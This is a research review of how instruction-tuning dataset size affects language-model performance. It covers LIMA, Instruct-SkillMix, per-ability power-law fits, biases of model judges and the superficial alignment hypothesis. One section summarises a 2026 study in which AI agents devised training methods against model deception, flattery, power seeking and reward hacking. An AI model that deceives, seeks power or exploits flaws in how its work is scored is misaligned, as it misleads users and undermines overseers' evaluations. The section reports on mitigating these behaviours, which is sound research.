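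The ranking was reversed when GPT-4 judged responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts: it preferred the LIMA-tuned 30B model to the one tuned on all 56,200 examples in 60.7% of comparisons. LIMA's test prompts resemble its training data, but GPT-4 also preferred the LIMA-tuned models on 300 prompts from the other dataset's test set.

The same judgments suggest that quantity mattered within the larger dataset. The model tuned on 1,000 random examples won 20.5% of comparisons against the LIMA-tuned 30B model, while the one tuned on all 56,200 won 39.3%. The benchmarks had shown no difference between the 1,000-example and 56,200-example models. Perhaps 1,000 random examples contained too few open-ended requests to teach a conversational style. Increasing the 7B model's training set from 5,000 examples to 59,300 raised its win rate only from 40.9% to 45.3%, a difference that could be chance with 300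 prompts. Jha and colleagues didn't repeat any training run, so the normal variation between runs is unknown, though a 19-point gap would be large for such variation.

Choosing the right examples worked better than adding more of the same. Combining LIMA's 1,000 examples with the random 1,000 raised the 30B model's win rate against the LIMA-tuned model to 46.7%, and its benchmark scores were very close to those from the full dataset. Combining LIMA's examples with 5,000 random ones raised the 7B model's win rate to 65.1%. A developer with either model could therefore do well on both measures with 2,000 to 6,000 examples.

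### Instruct-SkillMix: 1,000 to 4,000 examples on five base models

LIMA's examples took a lot of human work. In *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) made theirs with GPT-4-Turbo for under $600. They asked the model to list topics that users raise and the skills needed to answer them. Then they repeatedly gave it two random skills and had it write a request that needed both, along with a good response. In one such request, a high-school teacher asks for activities that build critical thinking through American literature. Five hundred skills make about 125,000 possible pairs, which keeps the requests varied.

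They tuned five base models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of these examples and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for the judge's preference for longer responses.

| Base model | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
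| LLaMA-2-13B | 22.7 | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.6 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 27.8 | 36.5 | 42.8 |

Four of the curves are roughly flat, but LLaMA-3-8B's score rose 15 points and was still rising at 4,000 examples, the largest size in the table. With an earlier version of the data, built from skills found in existing datasets, the same model gained about 5 points and stopped improving at 2,000. So even with the same judge and base model, the number of examples at which scores level off can depend on the method used to write them.

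Kaur and colleagues say that improvement stops at 4,000 examples, and suggest that by then more examples from the same teacher, GPT-4, have little left to add. At that point, a tuned model won nearly half its comparisons with GPT-4 on new questions from their own pipeline, and a perfect imitator would win exactly half. This explanation is plausible for the stronger models, but it explains less about LLaMA-2-7B, which levelled off while still losing about six in seven comparisons on AlpacaEval.

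Using a stronger model to write the responses helped even without new prompts. When GPT-4-Turbo instead of an older GPT-4 wrote the responses to the same 1,000 Alpaca prompts, Mistral's win rate rose from 10.1% to 19.6%. Bad responses did disproportionate harm. Kaur and colleagues replaced 20% of the responses in a 2,000-example set with long, deliberately sloppy ones, and Mistral's win rate fell from 36.2% to 24.6%. On the earlier version of the data, it fell from 31.6% to 0.8%. A developer who doubles a dataset by accepting weaker responses may therefore see no gain, or a loss, even if more good examples would have helped.

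### Length, style and correctness

A judge's preference for long responses can change which dataset seems best. Kaur and colleagues compared the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses and 1,000 random ones, all with new responses from GPT-4-Turbo. The model trained on the longest had the higher raw win rate, 35.2% to 20.9%, but the lower one after a correction for length, 19.6% to 23.5%. LIMA's ChatGPT grader had no such correction. Its scores may have stayed flat as the samples grew because every sample came from the same filtered pool, with answers of similar length and style, even if the larger samples improved something that hardly affected the scores.

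Jha and colleagues read some of their models' responses and found that the LIMA-tuned models tended to write longer answers with more bullet points. They warn that GPT-4 may favour both. Their judge also had to choose one response even when the two were equally good, which would turn a slight preference for a format into a clear win.

The choice of judge can also change how win rates vary with the number of examples. For Mistral tuned on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples from the earlier version of the Instruct-SkillMix data, corrected win rates were 27.5%, 31.6% and 29.8% with GPT-4 as the judge. When Kaur and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus judge the same models, the rates were 38.5%, 38.3% and 44.2%. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 examples therefore lowered the win rate by 1.8 points under GPT-4 but raised it by 5.9 points under Claude 3 Opus.

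Neither human nor model judges reliably test whether a response is correct. LLaMA-3-8B tuned on 4,000 Instruct-SkillMix examples had a win rate of 42.8%, compared with 22.9% for Meta's own chat version of the model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 51.1%, barely above the untuned base model's 50.0%, while Meta's version scored 76.1%. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 4,000 examples raised the win rate by 15 points but did not change the GSM8K score. This is not a flaw in the dataset, which was designed to teach conversation, but it means that win rates are a poor measure of mathematical ability. Models tuned on LIMA-style datasets have the same problem when researchers test them on mathematics. Kaur and colleagues also caution that a model that wins half its comparisons with a frontier model could still give unsuitable responses far too often for real use.

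### Larger datasets and newer base models

Judges' scores don't always plateau early. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) trained LLaMA-3-8B on random samples from a million machine-written instructions, starting at 100,000 and repeatedly doubling the size. Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose consistently, and Qwen-2.5-7B showed a similar trend. Even the smallest sample was probably larger than any in LIMA's quantity test. The instructions were designed to be varied and complicated, so larger samples may have kept adding new kinds of request, which larger samples from Stack Exchange alone could not do.

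A model can score well with far fewer than a million examples. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) reports that LLaMA-3-8B scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on 1.46 million examples, well below the 42.8 that Kaur and colleagues got with 4,000. The two teams report almost the same score for Meta's chat version, so the figures should be roughly comparable. However, the larger dataset covers harder and more varied work, and Kaur and colleagues used a teacher from the same family as the judge. When they checked for favouritism by using Claude as the judge instead, their models scored even higher. The 2025 paper also found that other datasets of similar or larger size did worse than its own, and concluded that enlarging an instruction set doesn't necessarily help.

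Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of LIMA's quantity test on a base model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest experiment, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from twelve base models of around 7 billion parameters, mostly on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. With 1,000 examples each, LIMA brought no substantial gain over Alpaca or UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations. That seems to contradict LIMA's win over Alpaca, but only two of the twelve benchmarks used a judge. The other ten tested areas such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge, where LIMA's style would help little.

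Harada and colleagues also compared tuning on 1,000 examples with tuning on 20,000 for three of the base models, all from 2024. They mapped the tuned models by the probabilities each gave to a set of texts, and the larger samples moved the models only slightly. This suggests that most of the change happens within the first 1,000 examples. However, two models can be close on such a map and still differ in how often they answer correctly.

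Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much information, rather than how many examples, it takes to adapt OLMo 3, a family of newer base models. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses obey instructions such as a word limit, every model reached its best score with little more than 1.25 megabytes. This is consistent with a small dataset being enough for obeying explicit instructions, but it doesn't establish how many ordinary training examples would achieve the same result.

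### Training-set size across 1,449 alignment methods

The largest recent collection of results on small training sets comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and made-up claims. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and saw its score on three to five safety benchmarks. Some benchmarks used a model as judge, while others applied fixed rules.

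The project produced 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues could extract a training-set size for 1,449 of them from the agents' written descriptions, and compared size with score separately for each behaviour. The median size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, so pooling all the methods would have mixed the effect of data size with the difficulty of the problem.

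The rank correlation between a method's amount of data and its score is +1 if methods with more data always score higher, −1 if they always score lower, and near 0 if there is no consistent pattern. For seven of the ten behaviours, it was between −0.12 and +0.11. The clearest exception was power seeking, at +0.64. The worst tenth of methods on that behaviour used 286 examples on average, and the best tenth used 530. Hallucination had a correlation of +0.66, but the worst and best tenths averaged 2,730 and 2,845 examples, too close for the difference to mean much. For reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, the correlation was +0.44, based on only 34 methods.

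This evidence is correlational because the agents changed the training objective, the filtering and the settings along with the amount of data. If one agent trains on 400 examples with a much better objective than another agent uses on 800, the smaller set will score higher even if both methods would have improved with more data. Chen and colleagues also call the analysis observational and say it can't show that adding data to a fixed method wouldn't help.

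The choice of training objective can matter a lot. In a separate test on flattery, agents that could build almost any data but use only supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. When Chen and colleagues also let them train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the best result rose to 18.7%. Each condition had only one run, but a difference that large between objectives could easily obscure a modest benefit from more examples. The short training time also discouraged very large datasets, so the flat results mostly apply to sets of hundreds to a few thousand examples.

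Chen and colleagues also tried a small dataset on a far stronger model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and graded the results with automated conversations that probe for bad behaviour. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some supervised training that included alignment data, so the result shows how far a few thousand chosen examples can move a partly trained model on ten measured behaviours. This is an easier problem than turning a base model into an assistant.

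## Ability-by-ability tests with checkable answers

When researchers count correct answers instead of asking a judge, performance often keeps rising well past the thousand or so training examples at which chat ratings can level off. How long the gains continue depends on the ability and the source of the training responses. Mathematics improved steadily in most of these experiments, code improved less predictably, and a few abilities hardly improved at all.

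### Accuracy and win rate on the same questions

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how far accuracy and win rate can diverge. They tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples from GSM8K. They repeated the comparison with multi-hop questions, which require finding one fact to reach another. For example, to say which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer, the model must first work out that she was Shirley Temple. GPT-4o compared the two models' responses using the judging prompt from *LIMA*.

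| Test | Accuracy after LIMA examples | Accuracy after task examples | Wins for the LIMA-tuned model | Wins for the task-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

The LIMA-tuned model answered only 14.7% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so GPT-4o must have preferred it despite a wrong answer in at least 70% of all the comparisons. GPT-4o probably preferred its style. The GSM8K examples taught the other model to write terse chains of sub-questions and calculations, while LIMA's examples taught the LIMA-tuned model to write like a helpful assistant. On the multi-hop questions, GPT-4o's preferences agreed with accuracy.

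The judging prompt came from an experiment on open-ended requests, and a judge told to check the arithmetic would probably do better, so the result doesn't rule out using models to judge mathematics.

### Fitting a curve to each ability

Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on one ability at a time, using training sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples where the data allowed. GSM8K supplied 7,500 mathematics examples, and another dataset supplied 2,700 multi-hop questions. They tested coding on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems whose answers are checked by running them, and instruction following on IFEval.

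Every run lasted three epochs, so larger datasets also meant more updates, though batch size grew with the dataset and reduced the difference. The training settings imply about 1,400 updates for 7,500 examples and 150 updates for 100 examples.

Scores followed a power law closely:

$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and task. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$, so a larger $b$ means a flatter curve. The fitted constants imply these gains per doubling, as a percentage of the current score:

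| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.5% | 15.0% | 9.5% |
| Multi-hop questions | 7.7% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Code | 10.2% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Instruction following, Conifer | 7.2% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Instruction following, Dolly | 4.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% |

Adding examples improved mathematics much more than code, at least for the two stronger models. For Llama-3-8B, the fitted curve rises from 36% to 62% in mathematics between 100 and 7,500 examples, but only from 33% to 40% in code between 100 and 10,000. Someone who looked only at code might well conclude that a few hundred examples are enough.

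The last two rows both use IFEval but differ in training data. At 5,000 examples, the fitted curves for Llama-3-8B give about 63% with Conifer and 46% with Dolly. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the difference to quality. But much of it may come from Conifer's resemblance to the test, since its prompts are full of explicit constraints, such as a required format or a list of points to cover, and IFEval tests whether a model follows such constraints.

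### The curve has to bend before 100%

A power law has no upper limit, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the true curves must flatten before the formulas reach that point. In mathematics, the formula for Llama-3-8B reaches 100% at about 280,000 examples. The formula for Llama-3-70B reaches it at about 30,000, only four times the size of the training set.

The measurements don't show what shape the curves take as they flatten. In mathematics, a log-linear curve drawn through the ends of the fitted Llama-3-8B curve stays within 2 points of it between 100 and 7,500 examples, but would reach 100% at around 3 million examples, whereas the fitted curve reaches it at 280,000. A third curve, in which each doubling of the examples cuts the error rate by a fixed share, would never pass 100%. Drawn through the same ends, it predicts 76% at 280,000 examples, but it fits the middle less well, giving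 52% at 1,000 examples, where the measured score was 46.5%.

Later evidence suggests that the curve can flatten early. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had 395,000 training examples for GSM8K, from a dataset that extends the benchmark's original training set. Their best score with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was 67.6%, and they could not get the 32-billion-parameter version much above 78.4%. These base models differ from the ones used to fit the curve, and variations on known problems may teach less than new problems would. Even so, the fitted curve is not a reliable way to predict the effect of ten or fifty times as much data.

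### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what the additional examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues examined wrong answers from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for formatting and reasoning errors, and also checked the mathematics answers for calculation errors. Formatting errors fell within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the training set grew.

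The early drop in format errors fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the continuing drop in reasoning errors counts against its stronger versions. Raghavendra and colleagues also report that total mistakes correlated more strongly with reasoning errors than with format errors, with $r^2$ values of 0.98 and 0.93 for Llama-3-8B in mathematics. That adds little, because the comparison covers only four versions of the model and almost any wrong answer to a word problem involves some faulty reasoning. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the model learned to reason better or learned to use an existing ability more reliably, and the team allows for both.

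They tested the claim about knowledge separately, with 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. They trained two versions of the model on these events, the base model and one that had first trained on multi-hop questions containing none of the new facts. Accuracy on multi-hop questions about the events rose from 12% to 37% for the base model and from 27% to 55% for the other. Fine-tuning can therefore add some usable knowledge.

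Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning practice makes a model better at absorbing new facts. But the two models gained about the same amount, 25 and 28 points, and the practised model simply started higher. The practice made a much clearer difference when the relevant event appeared in the prompt, where the base model scored 34% on the multi-hop questions and the practised model scored 71%.

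### Larger models gained more points

Raghavendra and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, though with fewer runs at the largest size because of the cost. Larger models did better at every amount of data. The fitted mathematics scores are:

| Model | 100 examples | 7,500 examples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 21 | 11 |
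| Llama-2-13B | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| Llama-2-70B | 44 | 82 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34 | 62 | 28 |
| Llama-3-70B | 53 | 86 | 33 |

The paper describes the larger models as improving at an increasing rate. This is true of the gain in points, but Llama-3-70B's score grew by 61% and Llama-3-8B's by 81%, so the smaller model gained more relative to its starting score.

The table also shows that more mathematics data did not make up for Llama-2-7B being a weaker base model. With 7,500 examples, it stayed well below Llama-3-8B with 100. The curves for the different base models never crossed within the tested range.

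### Mathematics, code and chat, alone and together

A year earlier, in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared three abilities on the same base models. They tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on GSM8K solutions, Code Alpaca programming examples or ShareGPT conversations. They trained on 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and all of each dataset, for three epochs each time.

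Mathematics scores rose with the amount of data at every model size. Code scores on HumanEval changed irregularly for the 7B and 13B models but rose roughly log-linearly for the 33B model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model could apply what it learned from Code Alpaca to test problems of a different kind. Noise could also explain the difference, since HumanEval has only 164 problems.

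Chat ability appeared somewhere between 1/256 and 1/64 of ShareGPT, or about 400 to 1,500 examples, and then kept improving slowly up to the full set, although their summary puts the plateau at roughly a thousand examples. A model judge graded the chat test, so the slow rise in its ratings can't be compared directly with the faster rise in mathematics accuracy. Still, the difference in shape between the two curves agrees with the experiments that used only one kind of measure.

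Dong and colleagues then combined the three datasets, taking the same fraction of each. The mixture usually did better than the matching single dataset when there was little data, but it did worse with the full datasets. For the 7B model, the change came between 1/64 and 1/16 of the full datasets. They think that different kinds of data help each other when examples are scarce but act as noise when there are plenty. Part of the benefit with little data could come from the mixture's size, because 1/256 of all three datasets contains more examples than 1/256 of one.

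The proportions mattered less than the amounts. When the team kept all the mathematics and code data and varied the amount of chat, mathematics scores barely changed but code scores fluctuated, perhaps because ShareGPT contains some code in a different format. Chat scores barely changed when the team kept all the conversations and varied the mathematics and code data. Training on one ability after another risked erasing what the model had learned first. Separating the datasets in time is therefore not enough to avoid the conflict between abilities, though the team's two-stage schedule reduced it.

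### Ten abilities in Chinese

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, widened the comparison to ten abilities. Their dataset, DoIT, has over 40,000 Chinese examples that people reviewed for correctness. In the main scaling experiment, they tuned Chinese versions of LLaMA with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They increased the number of examples about fourfold at each step, up to 1,000 per ability and 10,000 in total.

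Code generation, biology and history improved clearly with both more data and larger models. Creative writing improved at first and then plateaued. Ethics and role-play stayed flat regardless of data or model size, and Song and colleagues suggest that these abilities may need a different kind of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The results for open-ended abilities are hard to compare with chat ratings because the tests for creative writing, role-play and code didn't require the model to write anything. The researchers corrupted each correct response in two ways, by changing small details and by ignoring the instruction, and the model scored a point if it gave the correct response a higher probability than every corrupted one. A model could pass this test and still write a dull story. The flat role-play curve therefore shows only that training did not help the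 model recognise a good reply, not that the model plays roles badly.

Song and colleagues also found abilities for which more data could replace a larger model, and others for which it could not. In a later part of the work they tuned two newer base models, Qwen1.5 and Baichuan2, on logical reasoning and on continuing a novel:

| Base model and size | Logical reasoning: examples | Score | Novel continuation: examples | Score |
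|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 7B | 2,000 | 26 | 2,000 | 53 |
| Qwen1.5, 7B | 4,000 | 37 | 10,000 | 52 |
| Qwen1.5, 14B | 2,000 | 34 | 2,000 | 62 |
| Baichuan2, 7B | 2,000 | 25 | 2,000 | 37 |
| Baichuan2, 7B | 4,000 | 35 | 10,000 | 38 |
| Baichuan2, 13B | 2,000 | 36 | 2,000 | 57 |

Doubling the logical reasoning data helped a 7B model about as much as nearly doubling its size, but using five times as much fiction data had no effect. The tests are small, so a difference of a few points means little, but the same pattern appeared with both base models.

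Finally, Song and colleagues enlarged the training set from 10,000 to 40,000 examples. They cut ethics and role-play to 64 examples each and added as many as they could for the abilities that had improved with more data. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, the score rose from 34.6 to 37.6 for Chinese-LLaMA and from 42.2 to 46.6 for Baichuan2. For Qwen1.5, the strongest of the three, it rose only from 69.1 to 69.2. This suggests that a strong base model may already have most of what such examples teach. Some of the gains may come from the changed proportions rather than the larger training set.

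### Two million examples and a different result

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) seemed to find the reverse. They trained the 7.1-billion-parameter Bloomz on 200,000, 600,000, 1 million and 2 million Chinese examples written by ChatGPT, which also graded the responses to 12 kinds of request. They report in their summary that open-ended generation improved continuously with more data, while performance in mathematics and code stayed flat.

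Their detailed results are more mixed. Scores on writing tasks such as articles and emails improved up to 1 million examples and then levelled off. Mathematics and code followed the same pattern, although from a low level. Brainstorming was best at 200,000 examples. Scores kept rising up to 2 million on tasks such as extracting information, classifying text, summarising and answering factual questions.

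Several features of the experiment could explain why mathematics did so much worse than in the other work:

| | Raghavendra and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral | LLaMA | Bloomz, already tuned on many tasks |
| Mathematics responses | GSM8K solutions | GSM8K solutions, including model-written ones with correct answers | Written by ChatGPT, with errors |
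| Test questions | From the same benchmark | From the same benchmark | Also written by ChatGPT, with answers corrected by people |
| Grading | Comparison with a known answer | Comparison with a known answer | ChatGPT comparing with a known answer |

The base model probably matters. Ji and colleagues suggest that their model may have been too small to reason well. But size can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-7B's mathematics scores kept rising in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

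The source of the responses seems to matter more. Ji and colleagues describe ChatGPT's mathematics and code data as low quality, and suspect that adding more of it gave the model more errors to learn from. Song and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained on up to 41,000 examples with responses from GPT-4. The average score across their tests did not keep rising, whereas it did with human-reviewed data. The comparison favours the human-reviewed data because it came from the same sources as most of the tests, but it still shows that adding machine-written examples doesn't reliably improve every ability.

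ChatGPT's grading explains some of the results outside mathematics. It had no clear standard for judging brainstorming, and Ji and colleagues think it scored those responses generously, which could have hidden any improvement after 200,000 examples. For code, it had to judge whether a program would work, without being able to run it. For mathematics, it only had to compare two answers, so grading is a weaker explanation for those results.

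The range of training-set sizes also matters. Ji and colleagues' smallest set was already about twice as large as all of ShareGPT, and going from 1 million to 2 million is a single doubling. If a model answers 20% of 200 mathematics questions correctly, a gain as large as Llama-3-8B's in the earlier table would add about 2 points, less than the test's standard error. There could be slow progress within the apparent plateau, but hardly enough to make the model good at mathematics. Training Bloomz on checked solutions would show how much of the problem came from the data.

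### Imitating ChatGPT's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether a weaker model can catch up with a stronger one by training on its responses. They gathered ChatGPT responses from ShareGPT, from a collection of questions answered by both people and ChatGPT, and from chat servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of this data.

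On 255 prompts that excluded coding, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Their ratings soon stopped rising as the amount of data grew. Accuracy on MMLU, programming problems and Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, stayed flat or fell below that of the untuned base model.

In one example, a user asks how one machine-learning method improves on another. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct. The imitation model's answer has the same opening, list of differences and closing summary, but its content is completely wrong. A crowd worker without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors.

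Training for a narrow purpose worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, and models tuned on them improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT. As in the comparison of LIMA examples with mathematics examples, a relatively small set of examples close to the test beat general conversation. A larger base model also raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models, because matching ChatGPT by imitation would take a vastly larger and more varied dataset.

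Some of the decline on benchmarks may come from the training settings. The reported peak learning rate of 0.002 is 200 times the rate that Raghavendra and colleagues used, and large changes to the parameters can damage what a model already knows. Each model also trained for one epoch. If every run followed the standard settings, the smallest dataset gave about 5 updates and the largest about 2,300, so the quantity curve mixes the effect of more examples with that of much longer training. Even so, the additional training brought no benefit on these tests. The result applies to training on ordinary conversations with a 2023 chatbot, not to every dataset that a stronger model writes.

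### Measuring adaptation in bits

These experiments weaken the version of the superficial alignment hypothesis in which a small set of examples brings a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should concern how much information a model needs to perform well, whether or not it could still improve. They call the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score the complexity of the task, given the model:

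$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $P$ is a program that can use the model, with its length measured in bits. In this sense, a model has adapted superficially if a short program can score highly on a task that would be very complex without the model.

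Nobody can calculate the exact minimum program length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs and recorded the shortest they found for each score, which gives an upper limit on the minimum. Some programs contained a compressed prompt. Others contained compressed training examples and tuned the model on them before answering. A third kind contained the parameters of an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Prompts worked best for very short programs, training examples for medium-length ones and adapters for the longest.

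Before adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 545-byte program raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, 499 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. These programs are tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining, so it is very unlikely that the models learned arithmetic or French during adaptation.

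A short program can still depend on many training examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress the examples with the model itself, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. They report a size of about 30 million bits for their largest mathematics dataset. If that covers all 395,000 examples, the average is around 76 bits each, and 151 kilobytes could hold some 16,000 of them. That is more than twice the full GSM8K training set that Raghavendra and colleagues used. For an adapter, they count only the finished parameters, even if producing them took the entire dataset. The finding that adaptation needs little information is therefore compatible with the finding that developers need thousands of examples.

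They concede to the critics that some tasks may require arbitrarily large amounts of information to reach a particularly high score. Their largest programs barely improved on 78.4% on GSM8K, so they accept that reaching the limit there may take considerably more information than they tried. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, GSM8K scores levelled off only when the program was about 6.2 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the model itself.

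Their definition also makes the hypothesis easier to defend. If the hypothesis is only that many complex tasks become simple with access to a pretrained model, one ability that keeps improving with more data can't refute it. The original claim, that a model learns "almost entirely" in pretraining, was stronger, and the mathematics results are still evidence against its most literal reading.

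## Experiments that cross data amount with base-model size

Weaker base models generally need more examples to reach a given score. Researchers disagree about whether they also gain more from each doubling of the data, and there is very little evidence that they keep improving over more doublings. Part of the disagreement arises because some teams measured loss and others measured accuracy, but two teams got opposite results with the same base models, training set and test.

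### Three ways to need more data

Suppose a small model scores 40 after training on 1,000 examples, a large one scores 52, and both gain 2 points with every doubling. The small model needs 64,000 examples to reach 52. Yet each doubling is worth the same to both models, and their curves may well flatten at the same point. "Weaker models need more data" can therefore mean any of these claims:

- A weaker model needs more examples to reach a fixed score.
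- A weaker model gains more from each doubling of the data.
- A weaker model keeps improving up to a larger dataset before it reaches a plateau.

A developer with a target score wants to know how many examples it takes in total to reach it, while one deciding whether to double an existing dataset wants to know how much the doubling will improve the score and how soon further doublings will stop helping.

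A model can be weak because it has few parameters or because its pretraining was short or poor, so parameter count alone is a poor measure of strength. Harada and colleagues used base models that all had around 7 billion parameters, yet the choice of base model affected a tuned model's position on their map more than the choice of training data did.

### A joint law for model size and data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted one formula to both model size and data:

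$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss (prediction error) on test responses, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and $L - E$ is the excess loss. The team fitted the constants separately for each task and tuning method.

Take $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ as an illustration. Halving $N$ multiplies the excess loss by $2^{0.3}$, or 1.23. To cancel that, $D^{0.1}$ must grow by the same factor, so $D$ must grow by $2^3 = 8$. Doubling $D$ multiplies the excess loss by $2^{-0.1}$, or 0.933, whatever the size of the model. If the full-size model has an excess loss of 1.00 with 10,000 examples, the two models compare as follows:

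| Examples | Excess loss, full-size model | Excess loss, half-size model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 20,000 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| 80,000 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 160,000 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

The half-size model needs eight times as many examples to reach the same loss as the full-size model, but each doubling of the data cuts both models' excess loss by 6.7%. Because the half-size model starts with a higher excess loss, the first doubling lowers its loss slightly more, by 0.08 rather than 0.07.

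The formula contains no plateau, but the gain from doubling the data eventually becomes too small to measure. If an experimenter can't detect an improvement below 0.05, the full-size model will seem to level off at about 190,000 examples and the half-size model at about 1.5 million. A smaller model can therefore seem to level off later even if more data helps every model by the same fraction.

To fit the real exponents, Zhang and colleagues pretrained two families of bilingual models, one in English and German and one in English and Chinese, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. They then tuned the models on translation and on summarising news in four languages, with up to 25 million examples. In some runs they updated every parameter (full tuning), and in others they trained only a small adapter, such as the commonly used LoRA. The last two columns below follow from the fitted exponents.

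| Task | Tuning | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Cut in excess loss per doubling of data | Data needed to offset halving the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Full | 0.52 | 0.15 | 9.9% | 11 times |
| English to Chinese | Full | 0.34 | 0.14 | 9.2% | 5 times |
| Summarisation | Full | 0.24 | 0.087 | 5.9% | 7 times |
| English to German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 5.5% | 22 times |
| English to Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 1.7% | 5,400 times |
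| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 2.1% | 13 times |

A developer using full tuning could realistically make up for a smaller model with more data. This is much harder with LoRA because additional data helps less. For English-to-Chinese translation with LoRA, the small model would need 5,400 times as many examples to match the larger one, which is impractical.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter model, from 84 billion tokens to over 200 billion. With full tuning, the exponents for pretraining data were between 0.11 and 0.21, at most half those for model size. If the pretraining data were halved, only 2.3 to 2.6 times as much fine-tuning data would be needed to make up for it. On these tasks, more fine-tuning data therefore makes up for short pretraining more easily than for a small model. However, the team used checkpoints saved partway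 through one pretraining run, which they acknowledge is not ideal. They also suspect that pretraining data matters more for creative writing.

Whether the results show that data can replace model size depends on the form of the equation. Research on pretraining often uses an additive formula, $A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta} + E$. Under that formula, doubling the data removes the same amount of loss at every model size, and no amount of data can remove the loss caused by the model's small size. Zhang and colleagues compared this formula with a multiplicative one on held-out results. With full tuning, the multiplicative formula predicted better on all three tasks, with average errors of 0.005 to 0.008 compared with 0.007 to 0.021. With adapters, the two formulas did about equally well, so it is less certain in that case that data can replace size.

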